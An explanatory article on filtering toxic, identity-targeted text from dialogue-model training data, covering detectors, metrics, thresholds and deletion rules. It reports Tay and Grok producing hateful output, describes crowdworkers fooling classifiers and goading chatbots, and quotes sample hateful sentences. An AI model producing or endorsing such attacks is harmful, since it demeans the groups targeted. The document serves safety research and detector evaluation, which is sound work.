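# Filtering Training Data to Reduce Toxicity Toward Identity Groups in Dialogue Models, and Its Cost in Response Quality

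## Dialogue models, their training data and toxicity toward identity groups

A dialogue model is a language model that produces the next turn of a conversation. Developers train it on a very large amount of human conversation, most of it from the internet, and some of that conversation attacks people for their race, religion, gender, sexuality, disability or origin. A model trained on such text can learn to produce it. To reduce this risk, developers can filter the training data by using a program to score each example for toxicity and deleting those that score too high before training. Filters make mistakes, though, and even hostile conversation contains information about how people talk, so filtering can also make responses worse. To measure the effect, researchers compare the filtered model with an unfiltered baseline, which is the same model trained in the same way on the original data.

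Most of this research concerns open-domain dialogue, meaning conversation on any topic with no fixed task. An open-domain bot is much more likely to end up discussing immigrants, for example, than a bot that books restaurant tables.

### How a dialogue model learns to reply

Each training example pairs a context, which is everything said so far in a conversation, with a response, which is what somebody said next. If one person on a forum asks about weekend plans and another answers "hiking, if it stays dry", the question is the context and the answer is the response. If a third person then replies, the first two comments become the context for that reply.

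The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, a Microsoft dialogue model, write the probability of a whole response as a product: the probability of the first token given the context, times the probability of the second token given the context and the first token, and so on to the end. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make this sum as large as possible over all the pairs:

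$$\sum_{(x,\,y)} \log p(y \mid x) \;=\; \sum_{(x,\,y)} \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where x is the context, y the response a human actually gave, and y with subscript t its t-th token. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, use the same quantity with a minus sign in front, as a loss to minimise. Their chatbot is Facebook's BlenderBot.

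The objective rewards imitation of the corpus, whether or not the responses in it are true or decent. If someone in the corpus answered a question about refugees with a slur, the sum goes up when the model gives that slur more probability after that question.

### Where the conversations come from

Reddit has been the favourite source of training data because it has a great many threads, and they are already structured as conversations. Zhang and colleagues extracted 147 million exchanges from the years 2005 to 2017. They dropped replies that matched a large blocklist of offensive phrases and left out many subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that were likely to contain offensive content. They still withheld the code that generates replies, citing "occasional toxic outputs". Roller and colleagues used 1.5 billion Reddit comments and applied nine cleaning rules, which cover bots, web links,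 overlong comments and the like. None of them targets offensive language, although the rule that drops comments marked as removed presumably excluded some offensive ones that moderators had taken down.

Other corpora come from Twitter, film dialogue, technical help channels, and crowdworkers whom researchers pay to chat with each other. The crowdsourced sets are small and polite, so developers usually save them for fine-tuning, a later round of training on a smaller, selected corpus.

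Today's chat assistants are first pretrained on general web text, which is by far the largest round of training. They are then trained on conversations, typically with human judgements of which of two answers is better. The best versions of *DialoGPT* were already built partly this way, starting from GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages. For filtering, this means that hostile text can enter at either stage, and that most of what enters during pretraining is not conversation.

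In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) measured toxicity in four dialogue corpora with an automatic classifier that separates hate speech from language that is merely offensive. They then trained two dialogue models, HRED and its variant VHRED, on the Twitter corpus and ran the same classifier on the models' replies.

| Text | Flagged as hate speech | Flagged as offensive |
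|---|---|---|
| Twitter conversations | 31,122 (0.63%) | 179,075 (3.63%) |
| Reddit, politics | 482,876 (2.38%) | 912,055 (4.50%) |
| Film dialogue (Cornell corpus) | 2,020 (0.66%) | 6,953 (2.28%) |
| Ubuntu technical support | 503 (0.01%) | 4,661 (0.13%) |
| HRED replies, random sampling | 4,889 (0.65%) | 30,480 (4.06%) |
| HRED replies, beam search | 38 (0.01%) | 1,607 (0.21%) |
| VHRED replies, random sampling | 3,494 (0.47%) | 26,981 (3.60%) |
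| VHRED replies, beam search | 466 (0.06%) | 3,010 (0.48%) |

Although the percentages are small, 2.38% of the Reddit corpus is nearly half a million examples. The percentages are also rough, because the classifier made mistakes. On the Ubuntu corpus, it mistook programmers' talk of "killing" a process (stopping a program) for hate speech, and Henderson and colleagues had to correct the count. The table also leaves out any attacks the classifier missed.

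The lower half of the table shows that HRED imitated its training data. When it picked words at random in proportion to their probabilities, its rate of hate speech was 0.65%, close to the Twitter corpus's 0.63%. With beam search, which looks for the most probable reply, the same network produced 38 hateful replies instead of 4,889. Hateful replies were still possible, but they were seldom the most probable. A toxicity figure for a dialogue model therefore means little unless the method used to choose the words is also given.

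Roller and colleagues found something similar three years later, using a classifier that flags unsafe language in general. It flagged 18.5% of human replies on Reddit and 17.8% of the replies that a small Reddit-trained model gave in the same threads. These figures cannot be compared with those of Henderson and colleagues because the classifiers differ. When the researchers gave the model friendly conversations between crowdworkers to continue, the classifier flagged 12.1% of its replies, compared with 3.8% of the human replies, so some of the unsafe language it had learned from Reddit carried over. Fine-tuning the model on polite crowdsourced chats lowered its rate to 1.6%.

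### Attacks on groups, and what resembles them

Identity-targeted toxicity is text that attacks, demeans or stereotypes people for belonging to a group defined by race, religion, gender, sexuality, disability, origin or a similar trait. The exact list is a matter of convention. Henderson and colleagues take theirs from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, which names political opinion and property but covers sexuality and disability only under the catch-all "other status".

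A careless reader or a crude program can confuse several kinds of text. "This damn printer has jammed again" is profanity, but it harms no one. "You are a terrible cook" is a personal insult that targets someone for their cooking, not their identity. "My neighbour is Muslim and fasts during Ramadan" is a neutral identity mention, since it refers to a group without hostility. "People from that country are lazy" is identity-targeted toxicity, even though it contains no profanity. These kinds can also combine, as in "You are a terrible cook, like all men", which insults one person by insulting a group they belong to.

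A sentence can attack an identity group without using an offensive word. *SAFETYKIT* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022), a set of tools for testing chatbots, gives the example "Women exaggerate problems they have at work." A list of banned words would miss this sentence, so a filter has to consider its meaning to catch it.

In conversation, a reply that is harmless on its own can do harm by agreeing with a harmful remark, as when a model answers the remark about women with "So true." Dinan and colleagues call this the yea-sayer effect, as opposed to the instigator effect, where the system produces the harmful content itself. Their real example is Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which answered the same remark with "Heck women :(". A filter that checks responses without their contexts will keep every "So true" in the corpus. Even people have trouble identifying this kind of reply. Dinan and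 colleagues cite an attempt to label whether replies agreed with what came before, in which agreement between annotators reached only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Toxic output from users and instructions

Toxic language can also enter a dialogue model through user input. Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for young adults on Twitter, in 2016 and switched it off within 24 hours, by which time it was denying the Holocaust. According to the BBC's *Tay*, Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". Henderson and colleagues note that Tay's slurs had been present in the content it learned from, so input and training data are hard to separate when a bot learns from its users.

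In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update on 7 July had restored outdated instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep the reply engaging. xAI concluded that the instructions led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in the thread. This explanation doesn't rule out the training data as a contributing cause. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), Musk complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" to fix with instructions.

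Roller and colleagues had already warned that training on filtered data would not solve the problem by itself, because generative models tend to copy their context. A user who writes hostile messages can therefore get some hostile replies.

### Measuring the quality of a reply

Studies of dialogue models mostly measure response quality by perplexity, word-overlap F1 and engagingness. Each of these metrics can miss damage from filtering that a user would notice.

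Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a reference text, usually replies that humans wrote. For a text of m tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(w_i \mid \text{context},\, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

If the human reply has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the product of those probabilities is 1/64. Because there are three tokens, the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every token in the reply a probability of 1 would score 1.

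Perplexity is only a rough measure of fluency, though researchers often read it as one. Two models' scores are comparable only if both split text into the same tokens, and Roller and colleagues warn that their smallest model does not split text the same way as their larger ones. The score also depends on the reference text. If that text contains slurs, a model that gives slurs a low probability gets a worse score. Nor does perplexity reflect how the system chooses its words. Roller and colleagues had one model chat with no minimum reply length and then with replies of at least 20 tokens. Its perplexity is the same in both cases because the network is the same, but human judges preferred the longer replies by 83% to 17%.

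Word-overlap F1 compares the words of the model's response with those of a human reference response. Precision is the share of the response's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Take "i love my dog" as the response and "my dog is old" as the reference. They share "my" and "dog", so precision is 2/4, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 0.5. (Toxicity classifiers also have an F1 score, built from the same formula, but it counts correctly flagged texts and has nothing to do with shared words.)

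A good reply can score poorly on F1 because it need not share any words with the reference. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, give the example of "What are you doing tonight?", which has many sensible answers that share almost no words. A bad reply can also score well. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, report that always replying "i am you to do and your is like", a string of common words, would have beaten every entrant in the 2018 chatbot competition on F1. It scored 0.196 on the test set, while the best real model scored 0.195. A small change in F1 is therefore weak evidence of a change in response quality.

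Human judges assess engagingness. In the procedure of Li and colleagues, a judge sees two complete conversations side by side, one with each model, and answers the question "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Each model's score is the share of judgements it wins, and 50% means no detectable preference. Li and colleagues tried several wordings of the question and kept the one on which judges agreed most, 87.5% of the time. A model can also play both sides of the conversation, which saves money because people are then needed only for the judging.

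Engagingness comes closest to what a developer cares about, but measuring it can miss small differences between models. In a test by Roller and colleagues with about 140 judgements per pair of models, a 67–33 split was statistically significant and a 60–40 split was not. If a filter made a model slightly duller, a test of that size could fail to detect it.

### The conversations used for testing

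Four crowdsourced datasets turn up again and again as fine-tuning data and as tests:

- ConvAI2, the competition's dataset, has pairs of strangers getting to know each other, each playing a character described in a few sentences such as "I like to ski".
- Wizard of Wikipedia, from Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018), in *Wizard of Wikipedia*, has people discuss a topic while one of them can look things up in the encyclopedia.
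- Empathetic Dialogues, from Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, consists of 25,000 conversations in which one person describes an emotional situation and the other listens and responds.
- Blended Skill Talk, which *Can You Put it All Together* (2020) introduced, mixes personality, knowledge and empathy in a single conversation.

The crowdworkers had instructions not to use toxic language, which makes the datasets good for fine-tuning but somewhat limited for testing a filter. They seldom show how a model responds to a hostile user, or to a user who has just been attacked and wants to talk about it.

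Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, argue that fluency and relevance no longer distinguish modern chatbots, because nearly all of them manage both. They had three annotators read 100 conversations written by GPT-3.5. The annotators found no fluency problems, but they did find contradictions and lapses of common sense.

Developers now mostly use other tests. In MT-Bench, from 2023, a model answers 80 two-turn questions and GPT-4 grades the answers. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) reports that MT-Bench has 80% agreement with human preferences. Arena-Hard and WildBench use difficult requests from real users. MultiChallenge and the newer *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) and *SEQUOR* (2026) test longer conversations. The best known test is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better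 answer. Arena reported more than 82 million votes by June 2026.

Arena votes share the strength of the engagingness question they descend from, because people compare two answers directly. Absolute verdicts are much less stable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, followed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. The same judges therefore need to rate a filtered model and its baseline at the same time, since expectations change from year to year. A high rank is also no evidence that a model behaves well toward any particular group. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) points out that preference votes favour answers that seem helpful and only weakly constrain safety.

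## How text that attacks identity groups is detected

Every filter contains a detector, a program that either labels a text as toxic or not, or scores how likely it is to be toxic. If it returns a score, the developer picks a threshold and treats every text that scores above it as toxic. A false positive is a harmless text that the detector flags, and a false negative is a toxic text that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic texts that the detector flags. Classifier F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

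Most detectors are built to detect toxicity or offensive language in general, not attacks on identity groups in particular, so an insult to somebody's cooking can get the same score as an insult to their religion.

### Word lists

The simplest detector compares a text with a list of banned words and flags any match. It is fast enough to run on a whole web crawl, and anyone can check which word caused the match.

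What a word list catches depends on who wrote it and why. Research in this area often uses the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words" from the stock-photo company Shutterstock. Most of its entries are sexual. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, a raw crawl of the web, and C4, a cleaned corpus whose makers had applied this list. Harmful sexual pages made up 2.2% of Common Crawl and 0.5% of C4, while pages promoting hate or violence made up 0.2% of Common Crawl and 0.3% of C4. The two corpora also differ in other ways, but this pattern is what one would expect from a list that mostly targets sexual words.

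Hatebase is better suited to detecting text that attacks identity groups. Its vocabulary covers nationality, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and class, according to Hatebase's *The Platform*. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) used 1,532 Hatebase terms to search for abuse of women and racialised minorities in *ConvAbuse*, a study of abuse that users direct at chatbots. They note that most of the terms also have harmless meanings. The list is also ageing, since Hatebase retired the service in 2022 and left the website up as an archive.

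*Explain the Flag* (2026) used a newer method to build a list, collecting derogatory terms from Wiktionary and having a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, pick out those that people could use as hate speech. Human evaluators agreed with over 90% of the model's choices. The weak point was Wiktionary, which can lag behind changes in usage, especially when a group has reclaimed a slur.

Estimates of how much a word list misses vary widely. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, asked crowdworkers for 3,000 offensive messages, and only 18.2% contained a word from the Shutterstock list, so the list missed about 82%. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) tested a list of hate words on Twitter and found 14.6 hateful tweets without a listed word for every 100 with one, so that list would have missed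 about 13%. But 14% of the tweets in that dataset were hateful, while Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, found only 0.7% in a random sample. The dataset's selection method had evidently concentrated hateful tweets, and it may have favoured obvious hate, which a word list is more likely to catch.

Word lists are particularly misleading when the text comes from a model whose developers used one to filter its training data. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, ran a list and a classifier over replies to Reddit conversations. The list flagged 8.8% of human replies and the classifier flagged 16.5%. DialoGPT's developers had dropped training replies that matched a blocklist, and the list flagged only 0.1% of its replies, but the classifier flagged about a fifth.

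### Classifiers trained on labelled comments

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled. Dinan and colleagues started with BERT, a network that Google had pretrained on general text. BERT converts a comment into a row of 768 numbers, and an extra layer turns those numbers into a probability that the comment is offensive. Training adjusts the whole network until its probabilities fit the human labels. They also tried fastText, a simpler method that represents each word as a set of numbers, averages those sets across the comment, and ignores word order. On Wikipedia comments, BERT reached an F1 of 83.4% and fastText reached 71.4%.

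Those comments came from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, helped collect them and released them with the labels toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. Only the identity hate label corresponds to identity-targeted toxicity, but Dinan and colleagues merged all six into one "offensive" class, so a filter built this way cannot remove attacks on groups without also removing swearing.

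A second dataset from the same source, Civil Comments, has about 450,000 comments with a toxicity label and 24 identity labels, such as "muslim" and "female". The identity labels mark any mention of a group, hostile or not. Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, give the example "Muslims are being attacked daily", which has an identity label but is not labeled toxic. They also report that 61% of the toxic comments mention an identity, compared with 40% of the rest. A classifier can therefore fit its training data better by treating a mention as a sign of toxicity, which is one reason classifiers flag harmless mentions of some groups.

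Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, has been the standard classifier for most of the past decade. A researcher sends it a short text and receives a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with separate scores for identity attack, insult, threat, profanity and severe toxicity. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, and the company stopped handling access requests in February.

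Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Later work typically kept only the general toxicity score, although the identity-attack score was available. The review also lists faults that affect filtering. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so it could miss abuse later in a long comment. It scored one abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Two filters that used the same Perspective threshold of 0.5 in different years may therefore have removed quite different text.

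The main alternatives to Perspective have some of the same problems. Detoxify, the most popular open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the underlying model can change without a change of name, as Perspective's did.

### Classifiers hardened by people trying to fool them

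A classifier can score well on Wikipedia comments and still be easy to fool, so Dinan and colleagues tried to make theirs harder to fool by having crowdworkers attack it over three rounds. The workers wrote messages that they thought unacceptable in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance but that the BERT classifier marked as safe. After collecting 1,000 of these, the researchers retrained the classifier on them. In the next round, the workers had to fool both the original and the retrained version. For comparison, the researchers trained another classifier on the 3,000 ordinary offensive messages mentioned above, whose writers weren't trying to fool a classifier.

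The table gives F1 for the offensive class, in per cent. The tests built from crowdworkers' messages had nine safe messages for every offensive one.

| Test set | Wikipedia data only | Plus ordinary messages | Plus round 1 | Plus rounds 1–2 | Plus rounds 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
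| Round 1 attacks | 0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0 | 31.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |

The zeros are by construction, since each round consists of messages those classifiers missed. The informative comparison is in the bottom row, where the same number of extra offensive messages gave an F1 of 13.7% when people wrote them freely and 59.9% when people wrote them to evade detection. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because the hardened classifier's training data included other messages from round 3. But the workers also found it harder to win, and their average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third.

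On the Wikipedia comments, hardening the classifier raised recall from 81.5% to 86.1% but lowered precision from 85.3% to 71.4%. As a filter, the hardened classifier would remove more of the toxic text, but also considerably more harmless text.

Starting from a better network also helped. Xu and colleagues used the same kinds of labelled data with a larger network they had pretrained on Reddit, and F1 on the three rounds combined rose from 67.6% to 85.9%.

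### Classifiers that take the context as input

All the detectors described so far classify one utterance at a time, so they cannot catch a "So true" that endorses an attack. When Dinan and colleagues showed crowdworkers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive continuation, the workers' average score against the best hardened classifier rose back to 2.89 out of 5. In one example, a person mentions loving to read, and the worker replies "reading the menu doesnt count".

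The researchers collected 3,000 such replies and trained classifiers on them with and without the earlier turns. Adding the earlier turns lowered fastText's F1 from 37.1% to 23.6%, probably because its averaging blends the two speakers' words together. BERT's F1 rose from 56.8% to 60.5%. A version of BERT that marked which words belonged to the earlier turns and which to the reply improved more, from 59.0% to 66.4%.

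Xu and colleagues found a smaller benefit from context. They had crowdworkers goad chatbots into saying something offensive, which produced 5,784 conversations with a safety label on each utterance. A classifier trained on these conversations with context reached an F1 of 80.8% on held-out ones, compared with 78.3% without context. Their earlier classifiers, which were not trained on such conversations, reached about 61%. Training on this kind of conversation therefore mattered much more than access to the earlier turns. The two results are compatible because the replies in the 2019 experiment had to get past a classifier that didn't use context, and context should help most with such replies. Neither experiment measured agreement with attacks on groups separately.

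### Conditional-likelihood filtering

In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), Ngo, Raterink and colleagues at the AI company Cohere used a method that needs no labelled comments. They wrote a few sentences typical of the rhetoric they wanted to remove, which they call trigger phrases, such as "Black people are inferior to white people." They then added each phrase after the opening of every document and used a language model to calculate how probable the phrase was as a continuation. If a racist phrase is a likely continuation, the document probably expresses something similar.

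For a document excerpt d and a trigger phrase t made of n tokens, the language model gives

$$\log p(t \mid d) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid d,\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

and the document's score is the highest value over all the phrases in the set T:

$$s(d) = \max_{t \in T} \log p(t \mid d)$$

The filter removes the document if s(d) is above −4.0. This threshold makes most sense if the sum is divided by n to give an average per token. Without that division, a score of −4 would mean that the model assigned the whole sentence a probability of nearly 2%, which is implausibly high for almost any sentence.

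The scoring model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on unfiltered web text, which it needed to recognise rhetoric that attacks identity groups. The document and phrase together could total at most 384 tokens, so this approach relies on a page's opening being representative of the rest. The filter and a blocklist together removed 3.7% of the corpus.

Eleven of the company's employees then labelled a sample by hand. Of the documents proposed for removal, 9.43% were harmful, 5.86% discussed or opposed harmful views, and 83.16% were harmless. Of the documents to be kept, 0.66% were harmful. The score is therefore informative but very imprecise: harmful documents were 14 times as common among those proposed for removal as among those to be kept, yet most of the documents proposed for removal were harmless. If these proportions hold for the 3.7% that the filter removed, nearly two thirds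 of the harmful documents stayed in the corpus.

Filtering with the phrase "Antifa is anti-American" removed a tweet by Donald Trump about vote counting, a report about German car exports, and a newspaper's civility rules for commenters. These pages share a subject or setting with the phrase, which was apparently enough for a language model to assign the phrase a higher probability. Ngo and colleagues also report that phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia, and that smaller scoring models did not reliably find the right text. The advantage of the method is that anyone can aim the filter at a new kind of attack by writing a sentence, without first collecting thousands of labels.

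### Language models as judges

A developer can also describe the unwanted text in ordinary language and have a language model apply the description. Mendu and colleagues, at Microsoft, did this with GPT-4o, using a prompt that contains guidelines and worked examples. The model labels each web page as safe, "topical" or toxic in each of five categories of harm. The topical label is for pages that discuss something harmful without promoting it, such as a history of race riots. A classifier with only two labels would have to mark these pages as either safe or toxic.

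Two experts labelled 491 web pages as a test. Across all categories, the prompt had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79, while Perspective had 0.80 and 0.51. The comparison isn't quite fair to Perspective, because the categories include content it wasn't designed to find, such as drug dealing. On hate and violence, the category most relevant here, the prompt's precision was 0.73 and its recall 0.61, so it missed about four in ten of these pages, though there were only 43 in the test. Mendu and colleagues attribute the weak result to news reports that repeat a hateful statement without endorsing it.

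The prompt also did not transfer reliably from the model it was written for to other models. Its recall across all harms was 0.55 with Gemini 2 Flash, 0.23 with Gemma 2 27B, and 0.03 with a version of DeepSeek's R1. Anyone who switches to a different judge has to test the prompt again.

Running a large model over trillions of tokens is expensive, so Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels on 253,000 pages to train HarmFormer, a small classifier with 149 million parameters. Its F1 score was 0.85 across all harms but only 0.51 on hate and violence. GPT-4o also labeled the test set, so these scores measure how closely HarmFormer matches GPT-4o's labels, including the mistaken ones. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) similarly scores pretraining text for safety, because toxic material remains after filtering by web address and bad words.

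Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are ready-made judges with downloadable weights. The user supplies the policy as a prompt, so the same model could apply a narrow or broad definition of identity attack. Hartmann and colleagues observe that this lets whoever writes the prompt define toxicity. All the judges that Mendu and colleagues tested are now old, and today's best models would very likely do better. The price of running them over a whole corpus is still an obstacle, and the small classifiers that process most of the text still have to be trained on their judgments.

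### Why implicit and coded attacks get through

A classifier learns which words and word combinations tend to appear in text labelled toxic, and a sentence like "Women exaggerate problems they have at work" contains hardly any of them. Recognising the attack takes some knowledge of the world. Dinan and colleagues compared 100 offensive messages that got past their first classifier with 100 ordinary offensive messages. None of the missed messages contained profanity, compared with 13% of the ordinary ones. Negation appeared in 23% of the missed messages and 12% of the ordinary ones, and figurative language, such as "snakes hiding in the grass", in 19% and 11%. A quarter of the missed messages attacked a protected group, compared with 16% of the ordinary ones, though samples of 100 are too small to conclude much from that difference.

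Coded language is even harder to detect, because its writers choose it to escape notice. White supremacists write "88" for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. A classifier can learn this code if its training data contains enough labelled examples. It will probably miss a new code until somebody notices the code, labels examples of it and retrains the classifier, and by then its users may have switched to another.

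The labels can also be inconsistent. In ConvAbuse, annotators' agreement on whether abuse was explicit or implicit was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.96 for racism. Cercas Curry and colleagues explain that annotators of implicit abuse have to guess tone and intention from cues such as capital letters. If people cannot agree on which texts are implicit attacks, a classifier trained on their labels learns from contradictory examples.

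Tonneau and colleagues tested hate speech classifiers on ordinary posts. They took 240,000 random tweets from a single day in September 2022, in eight languages and from four English-speaking countries, and had three people label each one. Some of the tweets that were labelled harmless but got high scores from the classifiers quoted hate speech to question it. Others were replies such as "illegal migrants, they say it themselves", which might well be hateful, but nobody could tell without seeing the tweet they answered. The classifiers were also trained on academic datasets, which emphasise different groups from those attacked most on Twitter.

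### Rare attacks and the choice of threshold

Even a detector that classifies individual texts well will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 utterances, 7,000 are attacks on identity groups, and a classifier has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate. It correctly flags 6,300 attacks but also flags 19,860 of the 993,000 harmless utterances. Its precision is 6,300 out of 26,160, or 24%, so about three in four flagged utterances are harmless.

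In general, if π is the share of attacks in the corpus, r the recall and f the false positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

The same classifier would have a precision of 98% on a test set where half the texts are attacks, but 83% where one text in ten is an attack, which is the proportion of offensive messages in the tests by Dinan and colleagues. A published F1 is therefore a poor guide to how a filter will affect a real corpus.

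A Perspective score is easy to misread because the chance of toxicity it implies depends on how common toxic texts are in the corpus. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean a chance of about 1.6% in a corpus where only 0.7% of texts are toxic.

The invented share of 0.7% matches the average in the random tweets of Tonneau and colleagues, although they count attacks on political groups, so the share for identity groups as defined here is lower. They measured detectors by average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. A detector that ranked texts at random would get an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful texts. These are the results for English, in per cent:

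| Detector | Hand-built test sentences (HateCheck) | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, identity-attack score | 95.1 | 58.9 | 10.1 |
| Best open classifier | 82.2 | 38.2 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with a prompt | 88.5 | 38.8 | 4.6 |
| Aya 23 8B, with a prompt | 87.4 | 36.1 | 3.5 |

Much of the drop is due to the rarity of hateful tweets, and some of the rest is due to tweets that are offensive but not hateful. Across the languages and countries, these merely offensive tweets made up 32% of the 50 tweets that the best detector scored highest. No threshold brought both precision and recall above 50% in any of the samples. The two prompted models are small and date from 2024, so their poor results are weak evidence of how a large current model would perform.

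Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. In the invented corpus it might look like this:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed | Harmless flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 6% | 6,790 | 210 | 59,580 | 10% |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 6,300 | 700 | 19,860 | 24% |
| High | 70% | 0.3% | 4,900 | 2,100 | 2,979 | 62% |

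No single threshold suits every detector. When Mendu and colleagues tuned two detectors for the same task, the best threshold was 0.4 for Perspective and 0.05 for HateBERT, a classifier specialised in hate speech.

A precision of 24% is a less serious problem for a training-data filter than for a moderator, who would be wrongly deleting 19,860 people's comments. A developer with a million utterances can usually spare 2% of the harmless ones. However, the filter removes the harmless utterances that most resemble attacks, and many of these utterances mention the same groups. Raising the threshold spares more of them, but it also lets through the lowest-scoring attacks that the filter would otherwise have caught, which tend to be implicit.

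## What is deleted once text is flagged

When a detector flags a comment, the developer must decide how much to delete. A filter could remove only that comment, or also its replies, everything else the same person posted, or the whole forum. On a web page, where the flagged text may be one sentence among hundreds, it could remove just the sentence or the whole page. This choice can matter as much as the choice of detector. When Xu and colleagues cleaned a Reddit corpus with a safety classifier, one deletion rule left 70% of the data and another left 30%.

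### One attack in a five-turn thread

An invented thread shows how the rules differ. Ana writes that a refugee family has moved in next door and asks what to bring them. Ben replies that refugees are all thieves. Chloe tells him that this is untrue and that he hasn't even met the family. Ana thanks her and says she will bake a cake. Dev suggests fruit instead, in case somebody can't eat eggs.

The thread yields four training pairs, since Ana's opening question is not a response to anything. The table shows which responses the model would still learn from if the detector flagged only Ben's comment.

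| What the filter deletes | Ben's attack | Chloe's rebuttal | Ana's thanks | Dev's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a flagged response | deleted | kept | kept | kept |
| Pairs where the response or the turn just before it is flagged | deleted | deleted | kept | kept |
| Pairs where the response or any earlier turn is flagged | deleted | deleted | deleted | deleted |
| Responses by often-flagged authors, if Ben is one | deleted | kept | kept | kept |
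| Responses by often-flagged authors, if Ben is not one | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Blocked forums, if this is one | deleted | deleted | deleted | deleted |
| The whole thread, as a single document | deleted | deleted | deleted | deleted |

Checking only the response works well here. Ben's comment stays in the contexts of the three surviving pairs, but this does little harm if the model is trained only to predict the response. The model can then learn from Chloe's pair how to answer an attack without learning to make one.

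That protection depends on how the developer sets up training. Zhang and colleagues trained DialoGPT on whole reply chains, where every turn after the first counts as a response to the turns before it. In ordinary pretraining on web pages, the model predicts every token, so it learns to produce an attack wherever it appears on the page.

A filter that checks only the response keeps Chloe's rebuttal of Ben's attack, but it would also keep a reply of "So true." Checking the context removes both replies, because Ben's comment triggers the flag whatever Chloe writes. Under a rule like this, a detector that finds more attacks also leaves the model with fewer examples of good answers to them.

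A filter would need a detector that reads the context but scores only the reply to keep the rebuttal and drop the "So true". Classifiers of this kind exist, though people often disagree about whether a reply endorses what came before. Real detectors also misclassify some rebuttals. If Chloe had repeated Ben's words to reject them, the detector might have flagged her reply too, and then even the response-only rule would have deleted it.

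### Deleting pairs

DialoGPT's developers checked only the responses against their blocklist, but they checked both the context and the response for web links. They don't report how many examples the blocklist removed.

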